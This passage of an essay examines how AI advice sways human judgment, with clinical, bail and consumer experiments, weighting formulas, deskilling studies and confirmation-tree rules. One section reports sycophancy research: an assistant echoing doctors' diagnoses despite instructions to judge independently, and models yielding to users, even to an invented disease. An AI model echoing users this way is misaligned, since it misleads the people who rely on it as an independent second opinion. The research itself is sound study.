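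Agudo and colleagues propose instead that the human judge first, the AI give a second opinion to catch possible human errors, and an outside auditor or committee decide when the two disagree. The first judgment would then be useful even if the person who made it later wavered. This arrangement would also be expensive. If a court handled 1,000 bail cases a month and its commissioner disagreed with the formula as often as the Dane County commissioner did without seeing its recommendation, the committee would have to settle about 300 cases a month.

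All these rules depend on people taking their first answer seriously, and they may not. A commissioner who knows she will see the recommendation next could enter "signature bond" for everyone and only then think about the case. The radiologists' screen set the likelihood of every finding to 0% by default, and they left about three-quarters of the estimates unchanged. Most findings were absent, so these may have been honest estimates, but nobody could tell them from skipped questions. It would help a little to leave the answer blank until the person fills it in, and to check occasionally whether people's first answers are as accurate as the decisions they make when no AI is available.

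Habits like this would develop over weeks, but most of the experiments lasted a few dozen cases at most. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) plans to vary both the order and a warning about the AI's accuracy while people make repeated forecasts in an aviation-based task. This would test whether a written warning adds any benefit when people already judge first, and whether the benefit of judging first lasts as they get used to the system.

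## When the person and the AI assistant can sway each other

The Public Safety Assessment gave the Dane County commissioner the same recommendation whatever she thought of the defendant. But a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT gives an answer that depends on everything the user has typed, including the user's opinion. If the assistant answers first, the user may anchor on its answer. If the user answers first and the assistant reads that answer, the assistant may echo it, a tendency that AI researchers call sycophancy.

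This complicates the case for judging first, because the person's first answer can now change the advice.

### When an AI summary comes first

Amazon puts an AI summary of customer reviews on its product pages. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people read the summary before or after the reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

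Their regression gives the average shift towards the summary, on a five-point scale of how people felt about the product:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Averaged over both versions, the summary moved people more than twice as far when it came first (0.89 points against 0.39). The reviews moved people about equally in either position, so someone who read the summary first could still correct a mistaken impression by reading the reviews. But Wang and colleagues note that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

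People may have had a good reason to resist the summary when it came second. Someone who has just read four complaints about a camera may reasonably suspect that a summary full of praise is wrong, but if she reads the summary first, she has nothing to check it against.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating further. The reverse was true in only about 5%. Helpfulness is an imperfect measure of influence, though, because a review can help someone by confirming what she already thinks, without changing her rating. The purchases were also imaginary, and real summaries are usually less one-sided.

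### A trial with 70 doctors

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with an assistant that could read the user's answers. They gave a version of GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis. Seventy American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

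The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of the two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the assistant and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant, and could revise their answers. The assistant could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticising each one.

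| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (results) or 90% (abstract) |

The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% and 90%, probably because the first is a mean and the second is a rounded median, given as 89.5% in the discussion section. Neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse than the AI.

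Both orders clearly helped, although the trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the AI-second doctors' score on their first answers, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit from a second look at the case.

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. This was one of several secondary results, so it needs to be confirmed in another trial.

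In the AI-second group, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases after reading the assistant's analysis and made them worse in 12. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those doctors recorded no earlier answers.

### Did the order change the doctors or the advice?

The AI-first doctors may have done better than the AI-second doctors because the assistant influenced them more. The assistant scored higher than unaided doctors on average, so greater influence should have raised their scores. But it may also have given the AI-second doctors worse advice because it had read their answers.

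The researchers had tried to prevent this by instructing the assistant to complete an independent analysis before considering anything the doctor had written. While reading the transcripts, they saw signs that it was not following this instruction, and they ran an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They sampled 29 cases from each group, all based on the same two patients, and checked how often the assistant's supposedly independent analysis included everything on a doctor's list.

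| What the AI's analysis included | AI had seen the doctor's answers | AI had not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All of the doctor's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The right-hand column compares the assistant's analysis with the answers AI-second doctors gave for the same patients, so it shows how much overlap to expect when the assistant and the doctor work separately.

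For diagnoses, the percentages represent about 14 of 29 cases against 1 of 29, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the analysis covers only two patients, and the researchers used another AI model, GPT-4o, to decide whether two diagnoses matched. The analysis also doesn't show that the assistant changed the diagnosis it ranked first, because it might have added the doctor's ideas lower down the list.

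The assistant listed five diagnoses, so if three were already on the doctor's list, at most two were new to her. Even that overlap would make the assistant less useful as a second opinion, because a doctor who has missed the right diagnosis needs suggestions that aren't on her list.

A third group could show which explanation is right. These doctors would answer first, as the AI-second group did, but paste only the case into the assistant. If they did as well as the AI-first group, the problem would be that the assistant had seen the doctors' answers. If they did no better than the AI-second group, the doctors' reluctance to revise would be the more likely explanation.

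### Why an echo is worth less than agreement

Doctors tend to find an assistant's agreement reassuring. In both of Everett's groups, at least 96% of doctors said that seeing the assistant's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. How much their confidence should rise depends on whether the assistant had already seen the list.

Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of difficult cases. An assistant that hasn't seen her diagnosis gives the same one 80% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees with her, the chance that she is right is

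$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

Now suppose the assistant sees her diagnosis first and tends to echo it, agreeing 95% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. The chance becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.79$$

The assistant's agreement should raise her confidence from 70% to 95% in the first case but only to 79% in the second, though the two cases may look the same on her screen.

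### How far assistants move towards a user's view

Researchers usually measure echoing by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the user's stated opinion. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes a change in the model's judgment from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise. For example, an assistant that calls a doctor's diagnosis "a great thought" and then gives good reasons against it has flattered her without echoing her opinion.

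*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much a model's agreement with a claim changes when the user's wording leans for or against it. Across six models, the shift grew as users sounded more certain, so "I'm sure this is heart failure" should influence an assistant more than "this might be heart failure". Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced the shift to almost nothing, and the models still responded to real evidence.

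*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a possible reason why simple instructions work poorly. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The study found that a user's opinion affects this process several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves, so the model doesn't first find its own answer and then replace it with a more agreeable one. If GPT-4 works similarly, Everett's instruction to analyse the case independently was difficult to follow, because the doctor's answers were already in the text the model was processing.

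How often models give in varies widely between tests. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the rate was 5.5% for questions about symptoms and diagnosis. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 conversations between AI models and simulated emergency patients, and each judged that the model had given in about 45% of the time. The study used these conversations to check its automated graders, so 45% is not its overall rate. *Why LLMs Give In* also found that the medical question mattered more than the choice of model, so a hospital can't rely on a single sycophancy score when it buys an assistant.

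Models also gave in more often to users who claimed expertise. In longer conversations, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. At that ratio, a model that gave in to 5% of laypeople would give in to about 12% of physicians. Giving a physician's opinion more weight is often sensible, but it makes the model a weaker independent check on that opinion.

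A patient's opinion can change an AI model's diagnosis even when the opinion is absurd. In one example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B began with the correct diagnosis. When the simulated patient expressed a belief in "Vorliera syndrome", a disease invented for the study, the model moved it to the top of its list of diagnoses within one turn.

An assistant can also fail to object without agreeing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's opinions with their replies to the people who held those opinions. When a Llama model had independently disagreed with an opinion, 46.8% of its replies partly agreed with it. GPT-5 more often took no position, doing so in 17.6% of the cases where it had disagreed. A user may assume that the assistant has no objection if it doesn't state one.

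### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, includes human agency among its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. They may take a side when someone asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

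The Spec also limits how far a model should go in deciding what is good for someone. A model that privately decides what a person "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment", according to a Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

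In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself, and to be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles to fixed rules. It argues in *Claude's new constitution* that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, although it keeps some for especially dangerous behaviour.

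These principles don't settle who should answer first. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the most likely diagnosis. It could answer right away, since that is what she asked for, or it could first ask what she thinks, which might strengthen her ability to decide for herself. Asking would protect her from anchoring on its answer, but the assistant might then echo her opinion.

A rule against telling people what they want to hear doesn't fully solve this either. It clearly forbids flattery, but if the doctor's opinion influences the model's answer from the start, the model may have no franker answer to give. OpenAI also acknowledges, as Constantin reports, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

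Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so a hospital could set up its assistant to wait for the doctor's diagnosis before showing its own. A doctor working alone can get much the same protection by choosing what to type.

### Asking without revealing an answer

Suppose a doctor sees a 58-year-old woman who has been breathless for two days and has a swollen leg. Before opening the assistant, the doctor writes a private note estimating a 60% chance of heart failure and a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lungs.

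She then starts a new conversation and enters the patient's history, symptoms, examination and test results. She asks for the five most likely diagnoses, with a probability and the strongest supporting finding for each. She does not write "I think this is heart failure" or "Can we rule out heart failure?", because either would reveal which diagnosis she has in mind.

The assistant puts a blood clot first, at 50%, and heart failure second, at 25%. Its main stated reason is that only the left leg is swollen. The doctor compares this with her note and realises that she had paid little attention to the leg. She examines both legs again, confirms the difference and raises her estimate for a clot to 40%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between the estimate in her note and the assistant's, a weight on advice of 0.75.

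She changed her opinion a lot, but she had checked the reason for changing it. If the assistant had also ranked heart failure first, its opinion would have counted for more than a repetition of hers, although both would still have relied on the same examination.

Her opinion could still reach the assistant in other ways. The patient's notes might include a colleague's comment that the diagnosis is probably heart failure. The assistant might also remember an earlier conversation about the patient, and the new Model Spec includes guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. To prevent this, she would need to remove the comment and turn off the memory.

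Her choice of facts is harder to correct for. If she suspects heart failure, she may begin with the patient's history of heart disease and forget to mention a recent long flight, which would make a clot more likely. Even the order of the facts can matter. *CLIMB* (2026) tested AI models on patients who had two diseases, and GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose symptoms were mentioned first about twice as often as the other. The doctor could enter the same facts in a different order in another new conversation. If the assistant then put heart failure first, she would know to give neither ranking much weight.

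If she keeps her view private, the assistant can't criticise her reasoning, but she can ask it to once she has saved its first answer. If she then reveals that she suspected heart failure and the assistant moves it to the top of the list, she should look for a new medical reason for the change. Without one, the assistant is probably repeating her view, and its first answer is better evidence.

Everett's assistant received the case and the doctor's answers together, with an instruction to consider the case first. A program could instead send the model only the case, save its analysis, and then send the doctor's answers so that the model could compare the two.

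## The case that following good advice is no loss

The doctor who suspected heart failure moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's estimate, so by the definition used here her final judgment was not independent. But if her patient does have a blood clot, neither she nor the patient seems to have lost anything.

People ask for advice because they want it to influence them. A doctor who orders a blood test and then ignores the result has wasted the test, and nobody thinks her judgment needs protection from lab results. Her patient needs the right diagnosis and gains nothing if she reaches it unaided. On this view, a hospital that delays a good AI's answer, or words it so gently that doctors overlook it, puts its doctors' independence ahead of its patients' health.

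### Bias or reasonable updating?

People who hold this view can accept most of the research on AI advice and still object to the word "bias". The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this objection to Rastogi and colleagues' experiments on predicting which students would pass a class. Participants had learned during practice that the AI was 85% accurate, but secretly reversed predictions lowered its accuracy to 58% in the first experiment's main task.

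Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree about a student, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance that it is the AI is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.35}{0.85 \times 0.35 + 0.15 \times 0.65} \approx 0.75$$

She should therefore follow the AI's prediction. The AI's real accuracy was 58%, which lowers the chance that it is right to 43% and means she should keep her own answer, but she had no way of knowing this. Collins calls the AI's prediction a prior, meaning a reasonable starting belief, and argues that using it is not a bias just because it turned out to be wrong.

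Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue similarly that errors after wrong advice are an ordinary effect of misinformation. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the doctor will probably get the diagnosis wrong, and most people would blame the laboratory. By the same reasoning, the doctors in Pakistan who scored lower after researchers planted errors in their AI's recommendations were not necessarily biased. To prove bias, researchers would have to show that the doctors gave the recommendations more weight than they deserved.

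Collins thinks people more often give an AI too little weight than too much. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people chose to use a statistical model and could then adjust its forecasts. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 points did about as well as the model, but those who could change ten of the forecasts made them less accurate.

These arguments show that following wrong advice doesn't prove bias, but reasonable updating can't explain everything. It can't explain why a roll of the dice would influence a sentence for shoplifting, since the roll carries no information about the right sentence. It also can't explain why the order of the evidence would matter, since someone who correctly weighs her own reading and the AI's will reach the same answer whichever comes first. Yet the veterinary radiologists responded nearly twice as strongly to a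 red triangle when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. At least one group must have given the triangles the wrong weight. It may have been the group that diagnosed first, since the AI seems to have been right in most of the cases where they still disagreed with it.

### How much weight does good advice deserve?

For numerical estimates, the right weight depends on how precise each estimate is. Suppose a pathologist and an AI both estimate the share of tumour cells in an image. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Her errors have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and the AI's have one of 6. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

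$$\text{weight on the AI} = \frac{1/6^2}{1/6^2 + 1/12^2} = 0.8$$

If she estimates 40% and the AI estimates 60%, she should answer 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56%. The standard deviation of her error falls to about 5.4 points, lower than either could achieve alone. A weight of 0.8 is exactly right here, though it would look like extreme deference in an experiment.

If she gives the AI a weight of *w* instead, the standard deviation of her error is

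$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2 \times 12^2 + w^2 \times 6^2}$$

Weighting the two estimates equally (*w* = 0.5) gives an error of 6.7 points. This is much better than her 12 but worse than the AI's 6, so her patients would be better off if she copied the AI. She beats the AI only if she gives it a weight between 0.6 and 1.

The calculation changes if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight becomes

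$$\frac{12^2 - 0.5 \times 12 \times 6}{12^2 + 6^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 12 \times 6} = \frac{108}{108} = 1$$

At that point the pathologist's own estimate adds nothing, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want her errors to be unrelated to the AI's.

She also has to know how accurate the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an earlier theoretical analysis of combined judgments assumed that the reliability of each judgment was known. Hospitals can be badly wrong about how reliable an AI is. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

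### The break-even rule

For yes-or-no decisions, an institution can ask how often the AI has to be right before showing its advice does more good than harm. Suppose advice raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points when it is right and lowers it by *l* points when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, showing the advice helps on average when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

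In Xu and colleagues' skin disease experiment, correct advice raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 21. Showing the advice therefore improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 21/(13 + 21), or about 62%, of the time. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs, so showing its advice raised accuracy by roughly 7 points overall. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment on criminal cases gives a similar threshold of about 60%.

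Many AI systems are right well over 62% of the time, so under this rule it is better to show their advice, even though people follow some of their mistakes. But advice that raises accuracy overall can still lower it for a particular group. Suppose the skin disease AI is right for only half of patients with darker skin. If people respond to its advice in the same way, showing it lowers accuracy for those patients by 4 points.

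The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, the hospital needs to weigh the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Does a person with AI beat the AI alone?

If people should often follow a good AI, what do they add to it? In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with an advisory recommendation.

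People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was 73% accurate. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, below the 73% the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

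Most of the AI systems in that review were older and simpler than today's. Two years later the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

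The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The comparison is also harsh, since researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, which a hospital choosing an AI can't do. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern.

Trials with doctors are also consistent with this argument. Each row of the table shows either average scores or the share of correct diagnoses, so figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

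| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written cases, instructed GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the order | 90% (the paper also gives 87%) |
| Difficult kidney cases, GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), shows how the doctors did worse than the AI. The 53 doctors in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they got wrong at first and GPT-5 got right.

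Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this rate may understate how often wrong suggestions misled doctors. But the trial clearly found much more under-reliance than over-reliance, as Collins would expect.

Another result is less favourable to having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion. Doctors in the AI group got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. Those in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming, although chance differences between the groups could also have contributed. A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that doctors benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged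 first.

People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model's help scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of people alone and AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments in the 2024 review gave people little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. Doctors who use the same system for years might do better than participants who use it for an hour.

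### Do patients benefit?

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that AI advice can improve human decisions. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Readings with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, without raising the share of healthy women who got a false alarm. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

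Better decisions don't always lead to better health, though. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of nine primary care doctors, found that AI help raised the share of their plans that followed medical guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%. It also cites a randomised trial in real clinics, where another system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

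### Mistakes that repeat

The break-even rule applies to one decision at a time, but the same AI may advise thousands of people. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 10% of patients and their errors are unrelated. They then start following an AI that misdiagnoses only 5%. A patient who sees one doctor is better off. But before the AI arrived, two doctors would both have been wrong about only 1% of patients, so a second opinion usually exposed a mistake. If both doctors follow the same AI, they are both wrong about the same 5%, so a second opinion no longer catches the AI's mistakes.

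Responding to a study of AI in colonoscopy, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said some people might ask "who cares if more cancer is identified". Others, the expert said, might reply that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

Institutions usually promise that a human will catch such mistakes. But if an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the person checking it always agrees, she is also right 95 times and catches none of the five errors. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. A hospital can reasonably argue that its doctors should nearly always follow a very good AI, but it can't also claim that they are an effective check on it unless they have some way of forming a separate view.

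### Reasons, and questions with no right answer

The affected person may be owed more than an accurate decision. A man facing prison can expect the judge to explain why he deserves his sentence. A judge who tells him only that the tool is usually right has given a reason to trust the tool, but hasn't explained why he deserves the sentence. Responsibility can also become unclear because, as Sánchez notes, it spreads across the developers, the institution and the person using the AI.

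Defenders of following good advice can reply that doctors rely on laboratory tests they could not perform themselves, and still answer for the diagnosis. This is a good reply when the hospital has tested the AI and can show how often it is wrong. It is weaker for COMPAS, whose maker kept the method secret.

A harder problem is that precision weighting and the break-even rule both assume there is a right answer. A tumour either is or isn't a melanoma, but nobody can check whether 24 or 36 months is the right sentence for a burglary, so nobody can calculate how far off the judge or the AI is.

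An AI could instead predict the sentence that most judges would give, and researchers could measure its accuracy. Such a prediction would have helped the federal judge who gave 25 years for child abuse without knowing the usual sentence. But if judges are generally too harsh on a crime, an AI that predicts their sentences perfectly will recommend sentences that are too harsh.

Bail decisions involve both kinds of question. Whether a defendant will miss court has a factual answer, even if nobody knows it yet. How large that risk must be to justify holding him is a value judgment, and that judgment is already built into the formula that turns risk scores into a recommendation of cash bail.

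Medicine involves value judgments too. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors did, at a much higher projected cost. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how patients and hospitals weigh a small chance of finding something against the cost and worry.

### Does following good advice erode skill?

Someone who often follows an AI may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months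 before and after the AI's introduction.

| Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it arrived, though chance could explain that difference. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest instead that the AI had raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because their control groups were already relying on it.

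The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to letters about the study, described it as hypothesis-generating.

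A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the main Polish estimate but not a smaller one. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI. After they stopped, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was roughly what it had been before.

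The results may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss might be temporary. The Norwegian researchers also counted only larger polyps, and the AI may mostly affect how carefully doctors look for small ones.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave one task to a reliable AI can give more attention to others. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. This would preserve much of the benefit of good advice, but if doctors practise on real patients, those patients might receive less accurate care.

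### Which decisions favour which view

The argument for following good advice is strongest when the question has a right answer, the institution has measured the AI's accuracy on its own cases, and the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. Reading mammograms comes close to meeting these conditions. So does diagnosing a difficult kidney disease, if the AI does as well with real patients as with written cases. In such work, a doctor who keeps her wrong answer after seeing the right one preserves her independent judgment, but her patient gets worse care.

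The argument is much weaker for sentencing, where there is no correct number and the defendant is entitled to a judge's own reasons. It is also weak wherever an institution employs someone specifically to catch the AI's mistakes, because that job requires a view the AI has not influenced.

A bank can check whether its AI predicts loan defaults accurately, and a benefits office can check whether the claims its AI flags really contain errors. But neither check can settle how much risk the bank should accept or how much hardship justifies an exception to the rules.

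For bail in Dane County, the argument from accuracy provides little reason to defer, because the formula's decisions looked worse than the commissioner's.

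## Keeping human and AI judgments apart and combining them afterwards

A doctor who usually follows a good AI gets more diagnoses right, but she is no longer a separate check on it. A hospital could keep the AI from influencing her by never showing her its answer. She and the AI would each judge the case, and a fixed rule would combine their answers. Unlike in the judge-first order, she would not revise her answer afterwards.

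*Confirmation trees*, a 2023 paper on diagnosing skin lesions, proposed a rule for yes-or-no questions. A human expert and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) worked out how accurate the rule should be and how many people it needs.

### How accurate the tree should be

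Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*. Their errors are unrelated, and the tiebreaker answers without seeing anyone else's view. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

$$\text{accuracy} = \underbrace{ha}_{\text{first person and AI right}} + \underbrace{h(1-a)h}_{\text{only the AI wrong}} + \underbrace{(1-h)ah}_{\text{only the first person wrong}}$$

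If *h* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.8, the tree is right 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of the time, compared with 70% for one person and 80% for the AI. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so each case takes an average of 1.38 people. A majority vote among three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would be right 78.4% of the time and take an average of 2.42 people per case.

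The formula can also be written as

$$\text{accuracy} = h^2 + 2h(1-h)a$$

Here *h*² is the chance that both people would be right, and 2*h*(1 − *h*) is the chance that they would disagree. Whenever they would disagree, the tree ends with the AI's answer. The tree is therefore a majority vote among two people and an AI, in which the second person often doesn't have to vote.

The tree's accuracy has a ceiling because two people who are both wrong outvote even a perfect AI. With *h* at 0.7, the tree can't exceed 91%, and it does worse than the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. A hospital could raise the ceiling by using its best doctors as tiebreakers. If those doctors were right 85% of the time, the tree in the example would reach 88.3%, and they would see only 38% of the cases.

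### What shared mistakes do to the tree

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so their errors are usually related. Berger's group modelled this by letting the AI and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer. The copying represents anything that leads them to the same mistake, such as a misleading file. The table applies their model to the same example, with every individual's overall accuracy unchanged.

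| Shared mistakes | Tree is right | Tiebreaker needed | First person and AI agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 38% | 6% |
| AI copies the first person in a quarter of cases | 80.5% | 27.5% | 11% |
| The second person also copies the first, in 40% of cases | 76.3% | 27.5% | 11% |

When mistakes are shared, the tree needs fewer tiebreakers, so it looks more efficient, but more wrong answers pass unexamined. In the last row, the tree also does worse than the AI alone.

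Results on real data resemble that last row. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. The 2023 paper had reported that it beat the AI on skin lesions.

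The tree does better than a human vote partly because people's answers tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the AI's, as they did in five of the six datasets. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* likewise attributes the benefit of combining doctors with AI to the fact that they make different mistakes.

Other rules can make more use of a strong AI. Felipe Yáñez and colleagues weighted human and machine judgments by confidence. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports that the combination could outperform either one alone, even on tasks where the AI was already better than people. This method requires a confidence level with each answer, whereas the tree requires only a yes or no.

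### Ten datasets on advice and separate judgment

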